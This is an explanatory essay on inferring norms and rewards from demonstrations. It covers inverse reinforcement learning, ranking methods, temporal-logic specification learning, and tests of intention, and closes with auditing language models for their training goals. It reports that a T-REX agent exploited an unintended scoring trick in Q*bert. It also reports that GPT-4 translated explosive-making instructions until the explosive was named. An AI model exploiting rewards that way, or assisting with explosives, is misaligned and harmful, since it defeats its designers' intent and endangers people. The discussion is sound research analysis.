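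The designer could instead add the context to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. With five guests who each either want something or don't, there are 32 times as many states. Guo and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for planning grows with the square of the number of states, so it would increase about a thousandfold. The computation needed for their method grows only in proportion to the number of norms. This advantage depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't affect the context, which is doubtful even at the party, since a guest who has just received a drink presumably stops wanting one.

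They tested the method on the waiter and on a supply car that should meet a marathon runner at a station only when the runner wants a break. With 500 demonstrations in each case, the learner came close to the expert. Even with only one station, two of the three older IRL algorithms failed to learn that the car should keep away when the runner didn't need help. The older algorithms seem to have received the context as well, so the comparison measures how well a learner uses a context it is given. None of the methods could have discovered that the runner's tiredness mattered if the designer had left it out of the context.

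### When a norm and an interest never conflict

If all of a cashier's customers count their change, short-changing them would lose their business, so the cashier has a self-interested reason to be honest. The cashier may also have a norm against cheating, but it never requires anything the cashier wouldn't do out of self-interest. If the cashier always acts optimally, every honest transaction is equally likely with and without the norm, so observing these transactions never changes the odds that the cashier has it.

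A learner that allows for random errors will still find evidence for a norm. Suppose honesty is worth 3 more to the cashier than cheating. With $\beta = 1$, a cashier without the norm would cheat by mistake 4.7% of the time, so a hundred honest transactions favour a strictly obeyed norm by about 130 to 1. With $\beta = 2$, they favour it by only 1.3 to 1. The norm and the cashier's interest never conflict in these transactions, so the evidence comes only from the cashier making fewer mistakes than the model predicts without a norm.

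The cashier's motives conflict when a tourist doesn't know the coins. If cheating the tourist is worth 1 more than honesty and $\beta = 1$, a cashier without the norm would be honest only 27% of the time. Five honest transactions with tourists therefore favour the norm by about 700 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than the hundred honest transactions with regular customers.

A conflict between motives helps to measure their weights only if its outcome varies. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid, the wish to reach the good cell conflicted with the fear of the bad one, but the fear always outweighed the wish. Finding the point at which one motive starts to outweigh the other requires cases with different stakes, such as tourists with small banknotes and tourists with large ones.

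Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying a constraint completely when the learner knows the reward for each task. The learner must observe as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Each expert must also have given up some reward to respect the constraint. A 3×3 grid with four actions would need 36 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider this impractical, so they prove a weaker guarantee. If the learner sees enough tasks drawn at random from a population, it can act almost as safely as the experts, on average, in new tasks from the same population. If a learner has watched the cashier serve only regular customers, the guarantee doesn't cover what it does when a tourist comes in.

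## Further evidence: rankings, new settings, questions and sanctions

A learner can look for revealing cases, like the cashier's dealings with tourists, instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. It can also ask people to judge the demonstrations, listen to what they say about the norm, or watch how they treat those who break it. All of this evidence comes from people, so the learner needs assumptions about them too.

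### The lawn on a dry day

We have three explanations of the walker's detour: a norm, a dislike of wet shoes and a mistaken belief about the distances. We can add a fourth, a norm that applies only when the grass is wet and easily damaged. The table shows how often the walker would go round under each explanation, according to the two-route model with β = 1. We assume that a walker with a norm breaks it 5% of the time, that wet shoes are as bad as five extra steps, and that the mistaken walker thinks crossing takes 16 steps.

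| Explanation | Wet grass | Dry grass | Wet grass, waterproof boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm against walking on the grass | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Dislike of wet shoes | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| Norm against walking on wet grass | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Belief that crossing takes 16 steps | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A detour on a dry morning favours the general norm over a dislike of wet shoes by 53 to 1, while one on a wet morning favours it by only 1.3 to 1. It takes about 15 detours on wet mornings to give as much evidence as one on a dry morning. If the walker minds wet shoes as much as ten extra steps, detours on wet mornings don't favour the norm at all, but one on a dry morning is as informative as before.

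If the walker crosses on the dry morning, the general norm becomes unlikely, but the norm about wet grass and the dislike of wet shoes still make the same prediction. The learner can tell these two apart by watching the walker on a wet morning in waterproof boots. Changing the weather or footwear doesn't reveal the mistaken belief, because the belief affects the walker's choice in the same way every time. The learner needs a setting that changes the belief, such as a morning after someone has put up a sign with the distances.

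New settings therefore help most with mixed motives. They help with a false belief only if they change the belief or its effect on behaviour, and they don't remove random error. One crossing on a dry day favours the dislike over the general norm by 20 to 1 if norm-followers slip 5% of the time, but by only 3 to 1 if they slip 30% of the time. The comparison also assumes that nothing else has changed. On a dry day the park may be full of people, and a walker may stay off the grass because others are watching.

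### What a second environment can settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why an optimal agent's behaviour in one environment doesn't determine its reward. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and two quite different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal. An experimenter who can change the environment may be able to resolve the third ambiguity, but not the first two, because a constant or rescaled reward fits an optimal agent's behaviour equally well in every environment.

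For a demonstrator with some randomness, we can write down exactly what remains open. In the causal-entropy model, the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. If the demonstrator also earns a reward $r(s,a)$ at each step, rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The learner can observe the policy $\pi$ but not $V$, the value the demonstrator places on each state. Since any choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that one policy determines the reward only up to an arbitrary value function.

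Suppose the learner also observes the demonstrator in a second environment, with the same reward but different transition probabilities. The right-hand side must give the same $r$ in both. In a 3×3 grid with four actions, this condition gives 36 equations, one for each state and action, in 18 unknowns, the values of the nine states in each environment. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant. The constant can't be determined because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect anyone's choices.

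The same reasoning applies to the lawn. Let $g$ be the penalty for crossing the grass in any weather and $w$ the extra penalty when it is wet, both measured in steps. The log odds of going round are $\beta(g+w-4)$ on a wet day and $\beta(g-4)$ on a dry one. If the walker goes round 73% of the time in the wet and 1.8% in the dry, the log odds are +1 and −4. If β = 1, then $w=5$ and $g=0$. If β is unknown, the learner needs another setting, such as the paved square, where neither penalty applies.

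A second agent in the same environment can also take the place of a second environment, if it is more or less patient than the first. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which the behaviour of two experts who differ only in their discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant. Applying this would require finding two people with the same aims but different patience, and knowing how patient each one is. Skalse and Abate showed that even a slight error in the discount factor can ruin the inference.

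The 2022 paper also includes a negative result about variables that the agent's actions cannot affect, such as the weather. If the walker enjoys sunshine, this adds the same amount to the value of both routes, so the learner cannot detect it from any number of walks. The learner can only discover how the weather changes the walker's feelings about the grass.

These results describe what a learner could infer if it knew the policies exactly. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the earlier identifiability results all assume exponential discounting. So they don't cover someone who gives in at the doughnut shop because of hyperbolic discounting. They are also still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which already assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every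 state. A second environment helps only if the learner can assume that the demonstrator plans in a known way in both.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can request demonstrations should ask for them in situations where its remaining explanations predict different behavior. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the general norm and the dislike of wet shoes. It would need 0.69 nats of information to be certain which is right. Using the figures in the table, a demonstration on a dry morning would provide about 0.55 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for another on a wet morning.

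*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies this idea to finding the boundaries of forbidden regions. The learner chooses where each demonstration starts and ends, and the demonstrator supplies the path between. As in Chou and colleagues' earlier method, the learner uses the KKT conditions to find where a path touches a hidden boundary. It then fits these points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the boundary and gives a measure of uncertainty at every location.

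It then samples several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It looks for a start and a goal that are probably permitted but lie on opposite sides of that point, so that an efficient path between them has to bend there. To find the corner of a lawn, for example, it might ask someone to walk between two benches when the straight line between them just cuts the corner. The learner doesn't know whether the forbidden region bulges outwards or inwards at that point, so it requests a start and goal suited to each case.

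Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. In the hardest of three tests with a simulated vehicle, their method misclassified 11 of 2,500 test points (99.56% correct), while random choice misclassified 127 (94.92% correct). With a simulated quadcopter, their method scored 99.19% and random choice 94.23%, but in one of the simpler tests the scores were closer, at 97.62% and 96.92%. They conclude that the method needs substantially fewer demonstrations, but they measured accuracy after each round of requests and did not report how many demonstrations the method saves.

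The method addresses gaps in the evidence, such as ground that no demonstrator had a reason to visit. It doesn't correct the demonstrator's errors, because it assumes that every path is locally optimal for a known cost and obeys the constraint. The simulated paths met this assumption because they were generated by solving an optimisation problem, but a person starting from an unfamiliar bench might not find the best path. New starts and goals also don't distinguish a norm from other motives, since someone who dislikes wet shoes will go round the same corner.

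### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A ranking can show what a demonstrator was aiming for even if no demonstration achieved it. Suppose three walks include six, four and two steps on the grass, and someone ranks them from worst to best in that order. A learner that assumes all three are nearly optimal will conclude that a little grass is fine. If it fits the ranking instead, it will conclude that less grass is better, and may infer that none would be best.

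Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It trains a neural network to assign a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state, so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher totals. The predicted probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

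This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, but it now describes the person who ranks the trajectories. The demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad at the task. A constant reward also no longer fits all data, because it gives each of two equally long trajectories an even chance of being ranked higher. T-REX compares short segments of the demonstrations to get more training data from a small number of them. A reinforcement learner then looks for a policy that maximises the inferred reward.

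Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The table shows four of the results, each from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | The inferred reward tracked the true score well beyond the demonstrations |
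| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | The inferred reward tracked the score poorly, but the agent found a trick it could repeat for points |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | The agent came to prefer long games without a clear win or loss |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | The inferred reward probably did not extend beyond the demonstrations |

The Q\*bert result shows that outperforming a demonstrator does not prove that the learner understood the demonstrator's aim. The trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, did not appear in any demonstration.

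These rankings came from the true scores. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, the majority judgements were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A ranking can therefore compensate for random slips and even for a consistent lack of skill. It can also compensate for a false belief. Suppose the office worker watches a recording of a colleague leaving by the side door and learns that the door opens. If she then ranks the colleague's route above her own, she probably has no norm against using that door.

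To infer a norm in this way, the learner would need a ranking by compliance alone. A person who is asked which walk was "better" may prefer a quick walk across the grass to a slow one around it, and the ranking will then mix the norm with convenience. The demonstrations also have to vary in ways that separate the norm from other rules. If the walks with less grass are always longer, the ranking fits "take longer walks" equally well, much as the Pong agent learned to prefer long games. Comparing two walks of the same length, only one of which touches the grass, would remove this ambiguity.

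Ties are also evidence. A 12-step and a 14-step walk round the lawn comply equally, and a tie between them shows that speed isn't part of the norm. Brown and colleagues discarded pairs on which their workers were evenly split, which makes sense for scores but would waste this evidence. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show where compliance begins. A ranking that always favours less walking on the grass is consistent with a strict ban, but also with a rule that allows two steps on it.

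T-REX also worked fairly well when the researchers ranked demonstrations by when a learning agent produced them. This ranking assumes that the agent improves with practice. A newcomer to a city may obey more of its norms each month, but a new employee may obey every safety rule at first and later take shortcuts, so the ranking would place worse demonstrations above better ones.

### Acceptable and unacceptable runs

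A label supplies the missing threshold by marking a run as acceptable or unacceptable. If a distracted walker crosses the lawn, the recording counts as evidence against a norm of keeping off it, unless it is labelled "unacceptable", in which case it supports the norm.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer LTL formulas from labelled runs. Each candidate formula uses "and" to join clauses that specify what must always hold, what must eventually be done, and which tasks must come before others. Bayes' rule then combines a prior over the clauses with the likelihood of the labels to give each formula a probability.

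Shah and colleagues derive the likelihood by counting combinations of true and false clauses. A formula with $N$ clauses allows $2^N$ combinations, and only one satisfies the whole formula, so they assign a weight of $2^N$ to each acceptable run that satisfies the formula. Adding a clause that all the acceptable runs satisfy doubles each run's weight. A habit such as passing the pond can therefore enter the formula, as it could under the maximum-entropy score.

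An unacceptable run can break a formula of $N$ clauses in $2^N-1$ ways, so its weight is $2^N/(2^N-1)$. A run that breaks both a two-clause and a three-clause formula favours the shorter one by only 7 to 6. Unacceptable runs are therefore useful mainly when one candidate formula wrongly allows them. The method tolerates some mistakes, because a run that a formula misclassifies gets a small weight rather than zero. Shah and colleagues chose that weight so that one failing run would cancel out four satisfying ones.

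They tested the method on 71 demonstrations by six people setting a dinner table, all treated as acceptable. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, place whatever the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With one choice of prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations included a false rule that the fork must come before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke that rule. If each of them offsets the evidence from four demonstrations that followed it, together they offset 16 of the 67 that did.

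The other test used labels of both kinds. An expert judged whether 24 simulated air-combat exercises had achieved three objectives. The inferred formulas predicted the expert's verdicts on unseen exercises better than neural networks did. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the formula correctly included that limit. But it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75% of its fighters, which often happened in successful exercises but weren't necessary. To remove the weapons requirement, the learner would need an exercise in which few friendly aircraft were lost, the strike aircraft released no weapons, and the expert judged that the objective was met.

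Labels can therefore correct for a demonstrator's slips, false beliefs and competing motives, provided the labeller knows the norm and judges only whether the run complied with it.

Labellers also make mistakes, so *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the runs. It turns the search into a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some conditions, here the rules of the logic, and as many of the others as it can, here agreement with each label. The learner tries formulas of size one, then two, and so on until one is accurate enough.

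The researchers flipped up to 5% of the labels at random in 148 datasets. A method that had to fit every label failed to finish within 15 minutes on 124 of them. Allowing 10% errors reduced the number of failures to 40, and the average formula shrank from 5.96 to 2.54 symbols and operators. These figures measure speed and simplicity, not whether the learner found the intended formula.

Tolerance for errors can also make a learner miss a norm that is rarely violated. Suppose a learner has 99 acceptable walks round the lawn and one unacceptable walk across it. The formula "always true" misclassifies only 1% of them, and no formula is simpler. Gaglione and colleagues noticed this problem with unbalanced data, and their second algorithm gives the acceptable and unacceptable runs equal total weight. This reweighting does not help with systematic errors. If a park keeper labels every ball game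 a violation because of the noise, the learner will treat the keeper's dislike as part of the norm.

### Stated rules and corrections

Sometimes the easiest way to explain a demonstration is to ask the demonstrator. From observation alone, the learner had odds of 10 to 1 that the office worker avoids the side door because of a false belief rather than a norm. Suppose it asks her why, and she replies that the door is locked. If she would say this 90% of the time when she holds the false belief and 5% of the time when she is following the norm, the odds rise to 180 to 1.

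This assumes that she knows her reason and is willing to give it. Someone who avoids the door out of superstition may find "it's locked" a convenient answer. If she would give that answer equally often whether her real reason was the lock or superstition, the learner gains nothing by asking.

People also leave things out when they state rules, as participants did in the object-placement experiment. A "Keep off the grass" sign, for example, does not mention that the gardener may walk on the grass to mow it. The sign is also better evidence of a norm in the park than of a walker's motive, because it does not show whether the walker accepts the rule.

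A learner that already has part of the norm in words can use it to judge flawed demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user writes rules in a relative of LTL that measures how far a run satisfies or breaks each rule. The method ranks the demonstrations by a score that combines these measures and gives more weight to essential rules than to preferences such as efficiency. When a demonstration breaks an essential rule, the method penalises only the states where the violation happened, so one step on the grass doesn't count against the rest of the walk.

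A later version, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), also scores the learner's own attempts, so the learner can improve on its demonstrators. The method can rank by compliance only because it assumes that the user has already written the norm down correctly. It removes random errors from the demonstrations but doesn't correct the user's own omissions.

Corrections require less foresight, because people often recognise a violation they would not have thought to mention. If someone steers a robot off the lawn and onto the path, the learner can treat this as a choice between two routes, assuming the person understood what the robot was about to do. The correction doesn't depend on the robot's skill, but its motive may still be unclear, since the person could be enforcing a norm, protecting the robot from mud, or clearing the way for a picnic.

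The absence of a correction is much harder to interpret. Suppose a robot crosses a lawn ten times and nobody objects. Suppose also that bystanders notice one crossing in five and, if there is a norm against crossing, correct 80% of those they notice. Even with the norm, each crossing has an 84% chance of passing without comment, so ten uncorrected crossings count against the norm by less than 6 to 1. A learner that wrongly assumed bystanders see every crossing would calculate nearly 10 million to 1.

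### Punishing violators

Someone who merely dislikes wet shoes has little reason to care whether other people's get wet. If the walker tells off a stranger for crossing the lawn, that is evidence of a norm that the walker's own route could not provide, even on a wet day. Suppose a walker with the norm would object 30% of the time and one with only the dislike would object 1% of the time. One telling-off then favours the norm by 30 to 1, about as much as 13 wet mornings do.

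The strength of silence as evidence again depends on the person. With the same figures, if ten strangers cross and the walker objects to none of them, that silence favours the dislike over the norm by 32 to 1. If the walker is shy and would object only 3% of the time even with the norm, it favours the dislike by just 1.2 to 1.

Sanctions can also help a learner infer a norm that people often break. In Oldenburg and Tan's orchard, if the cleaner had complained after each missed payment, the complaints would have been evidence that the farmers were obliged to pay. The learner would have to assume that the complaints were about a broken norm, since an unpaid cleaner also has a selfish reason to complain.

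A punishment rarely identifies the offence by itself. If a warden stops a teenager who is crossing the lawn with a dog and loud music, the reason could be walking on the grass, the dog or the music. Wardens may also enforce a norm unevenly. If they stop only teenagers, a learner may conclude that adults are allowed on the grass. This would predict the wardens' behaviour well, but it would be wrong about the rule if the rule covers everyone. Punishing others also does not prove that the punisher obeys the norm, because people sometimes enforce rules they break themselves.

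Sanctions make it harder to infer the motives of the people they threaten. If the risk of a fine is as bad as eight extra steps, a walker who doesn't accept the norm treats the 8-step route across the lawn as if it took 16. With β = 1, this walker goes round 98% of the time, at least as reliably as someone who accepts the norm. To tell the two apart, the learner would have to watch them when they know the warden is off duty and nobody else is in the park.

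## Whether the inferred norm is the demonstrator's reason

Norm inference returns a formula whether or not the demonstrator follows a norm. Kasenberg and colleagues tested how useful the formula is when there is no norm by running their learner on demonstrators driven only by rewards.

### Looking for norms where there are none

In each of 50 trials, the researchers drew a random reward for every cell of a 4×4 grid from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrator could move in four directions. Each move went the intended way 80% of the time and otherwise in one of the other three directions. If the demonstrator walked into a wall, it stayed where it was. It planned optimally for its rewards and produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each.

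The learner never saw the rewards. It had one proposition for each cell and searched for formulas using the violation-cost method. It then planned for each formula the search returned and acted on the plan for another 30 runs. In many cases it earned almost as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues show this in a scatter plot but give no average and don't say how often the learner did badly.

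Kasenberg and colleagues count the result as a success for Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. His two other stances treat the thing as a collection of atoms or as something designed for a purpose. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything useful about its circuits. The assumption works whether or not the computer wants anything. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that assuming a norm can be useful in the same way.

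They call the resulting argument a "normative wager". Standard IRL cannot represent the demonstrator's norm if that norm depends on the past, whereas norm inference can still find useful properties of the demonstrator's behaviour even if the demonstrator is following a reward. Inferring norms therefore seems the safer choice.

However, the wager is based only on how well the learner copies the behaviour, and leaves out the harm that can come from believing in a norm that doesn't exist. A robot that goes round the lawn because it has mistaken the demonstrator's preference for a rule does little harm, but the mistake matters if the robot also tells visitors that crossing is forbidden or reports those who cross.

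The learner's success probably has a simple explanation. Twelve of the 16 cells lie along a wall, where an agent can stay put by walking into it. If the most rewarding cell is a corner and its neighbours are much worse, the demonstrator will go there and leave only when it slips. In the long run it will spend more than 80% of its time there, compared with about 6% for an agent acting at random. "Always be in that corner" has only two symbols and fits this behaviour very well. (These figures are calculated from the rules of the grid. Kasenberg and colleagues don't list the formulas that the search returned.)

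The connection between the norm and the taste is closer than a good fit. The violation cost of "always be in the corner" is

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not in corner at } t} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{in corner at } t}$$

An agent that minimises the left-hand side also maximises a reward of 1 for every step in the corner. The norm-follower and the agent that likes the corner therefore have the same objective and would act alike in every environment. Likewise, a walker who follows the norm "never walk on the lawn" would act just like one who dislikes the feel of grass. Observing a walker on a dry morning can reveal that they avoid the lawn only because they dislike wet shoes, but no change in the weather or the route will distinguish a walker who dislikes grass itself from one who follows the norm.

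### From a good fit to a reason

The usual argument that a demonstrator was trying to satisfy an inferred norm is that the norm's formula fits the behaviour much better than chance, is short, and predicts what the demonstrator does elsewhere.

A good fit alone doesn't support this conclusion, since the reward-driven demonstrators produced good fits without any norm.

A short formula is less likely to fit by coincidence, but a formula's length depends on the vocabulary the designer supplied. "Always be in the corner" takes two symbols if each cell has its own proposition, but four if the propositions describe rows and columns, as in G(row1 ∧ column1), although the demonstrator has not changed. A preference for short formulas can even count against the true norm, as it did with the vacuum cleaner.

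Predicting behaviour in new settings is a harder test. Suppose the demonstrator's favourite corner has a reward of 2, the opposite corner has 1.8, and every other cell has 0. If someone blocks the favourite corner, the demonstrator will head for the opposite corner. A learner that inferred "always be in the favourite corner" has no basis for predicting this, because every remaining cell violates that norm equally.

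But a formula can also pass this test without being anyone's reason. Young sunflowers turn to follow the sun, so "always face the sun" predicts what they will do in fields where nobody has watched them, even though they aren't trying to comply with a rule.

Calling a norm the demonstrator's reason implies that the behaviour depends on it. If the walker goes round the lawn because of a norm, the walker would behave differently without that norm, all else being equal. A learner can describe a thousand walks and predict the next thousand without learning whether the behaviour depends on the norm, because the norm was in force during all of them.

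### Norms, habits and shared preferences

What would have to change depends on what a norm is. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow, on condition that they believe enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't.

These conditions separate norms from other regularities that look the same to an observer. Suppose everyone in a town walks round the lawn instead of across it. The table shows what a typical resident would do after learning something new about the other residents.

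| Why the resident goes round | Learns that most people now cross | Learns that nobody would mind |
|---|---|---|
| A social norm | Crosses | Crosses |
| Wanting to do what others do | Crosses | Goes round |
| A dislike of wet shoes | Goes round | Goes round |
| A habit | Goes round | Goes round |
| A personal conviction that trampling plants is wrong | Goes round | Goes round |

Other changes can distinguish between the last three rows. If the council paves over the lawn, residents who dislike wet shoes or worry about the plants can start crossing at once, while those who go round it out of habit may keep doing so for weeks before they notice they no longer need to.

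Under this definition, a social norm consists partly of what other people believe and expect, so a learner that watches only one walker can at most find a personal rule. Sanctions are useful evidence because they show what at least one member of the group expects.

The definition also changes what counts as a mistake. A resident who stops going round after seeing ten neighbours cross hasn't made one, because the norm applied only while others followed it. A learner that assumes an unconditional rule will attribute the crossing to carelessness or conclude that there was never a norm. Conversely, if all the residents drop litter because they expect everyone else to, but each would stop if the others did, Bicchieri would say that a norm against littering exists and nobody is following it. A learner couldn't detect that norm from behaviour alone.

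A formula could include these conditions if the learner had propositions such as "most people keep off the lawn" and "others would object". The learner can observe the first by counting walkers, but the second is about beliefs, and none of the grids in these experiments has a proposition like it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Without such a model, researchers can check an inferred formula only against what people do and say.

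### Changing an outcome and watching for a response

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn dependence into a test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

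To state this precisely, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's total utility. The agent intends the outcomes in a set $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set has this property. Here $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility the agent would get if the outcomes in $Y$ were fixed at the values they have under $\pi$. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that it doesn't count outcomes that would have happened by luck.

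Holding a set of outcomes fixed matters because an agent can have several reasons at once. Suppose the walker in the park wants to avoid wet shoes, trampled grass or both, and counts each outcome they want to avoid as being as bad as 5 extra steps. The short cut saves 4 steps. Three interventions hold different outcomes fixed. Waterproof boots keep the shoes dry, dry boards over the lawn protect both shoes and grass, and boards covered in puddles protect only the grass.

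| What the walker cares about besides distance | Waterproof boots | Dry boards | Boards with puddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry shoes | Crosses | Crosses | Goes round |
| Keeping off the grass | Goes round | Crosses | Crosses |
| Both | Goes round | Crosses | Goes round |

If a walker has both reasons, changing only the boots or only the puddled boards doesn't change the route, because either reason is enough to justify the detour. An observer who held one outcome fixed at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The definition avoids this error because crossing becomes as good as going round only when both outcomes are held fixed, so both count as intended.

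The test shows which outcome matters to the walker, but it still doesn't distinguish a norm from a dislike of grass, since a walker with either would cross on the boards. To distinguish them, an observer would also have to change what the walker believes about other people, as in the table for the town.

Observers usually don't know the agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone fixes that outcome, again provided that no smaller set would do. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would act optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains.

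Demonstrators who make mistakes don't meet these conditions. A walker with a strong habit will ignore the boards at first, so the test will miss a reason the walker has. A careless walker may cross by mistake on the morning the boards arrive, so an observer needs many mornings before and after to tell a response from a slip. False beliefs cause a different problem. The office worker thinks the side door is locked, so a guarantee that it would get her outside doesn't affect her route. An observer who overlooked her belief would conclude that getting outside wasn't her aim. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's model of the world has to match the agent's.

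Where the conditions roughly hold, the test can separate formulas that fit equally well. In the video game CoinRun, the player earns a reward for collecting a coin, which in the standard version is always at the far right of the level. Every successful run therefore satisfies both "eventually reach the coin" and "eventually reach the end of the level", which are equally short. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of a trained agent, and the agent carried on to the end of the level as before. Ward and colleagues conclude that collecting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for what the agent did. A different agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour when the coin moved.

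Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model intended to get the user to seek medical help, since it changed its advice once that outcome was guaranteed.

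Another of their examples shows how such a test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4. A sign in the park that reads "Nobody minds if you cross" has the same drawback, because it may also draw attention to a short cut the walker had never considered.

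### Recovering a known training goal

No one can directly check whether an inferred norm is a person's actual reason. Language models are a partial substitute for people, because researchers can train a model on a known reward and then try to infer that reward from the model's outputs.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic classifier as the reward. With 70 million and 410 million parameters, both models were very small by current standards. The researchers then used an IRL method that looks for a reward that scores preferred texts well above rejected ones. The inferred rewards correctly classified 84.2% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing.

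As a further check, the researchers retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. The table shows the probability of a toxic response to a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before training against toxicity | After training on the true reward | After training on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

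The inferred reward therefore worked about as well as the true one. But Joselowitz and colleagues gave the method sentences they had already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it didn't have to discover that the training had targeted toxicity rather than length or politeness. Training had also hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, which left little evidence of a goal to recover, yet its inferred reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. Much of the accuracy may have come from the sorted sentences and the larger model's better representation of language, rather than from evidence of the training goal.

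The results were also ambiguous. The researchers saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller model, eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a user can choose the version that suits the task. It is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know which goal the model actually has.

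*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The method represents each text as a list of features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$. It treats each output of the trained model as preferable to the original model's output for the same prompt, and calculates the probability of these preferences with the two-option Boltzmann formula that T-REX uses for rankings. It processes the data in rounds, starting each round with the distribution over $\theta$ from the previous one. Bou and colleagues treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and a widening one as a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model.

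The definitions don't support this use of the measure. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weight on feature $i$, the best fit after each round satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{old}}^2} + h_i, \qquad h_i \ge 0$$

where $h_i$ is the average curvature that the new data add, which is never negative for this likelihood. The distribution therefore cannot widen if the fit is exact, even if half the pairs contradict the other half. A learner can become steadily more certain of a wrong reward, just as more evenings made a learner surer that the office worker had a norm against the side door.

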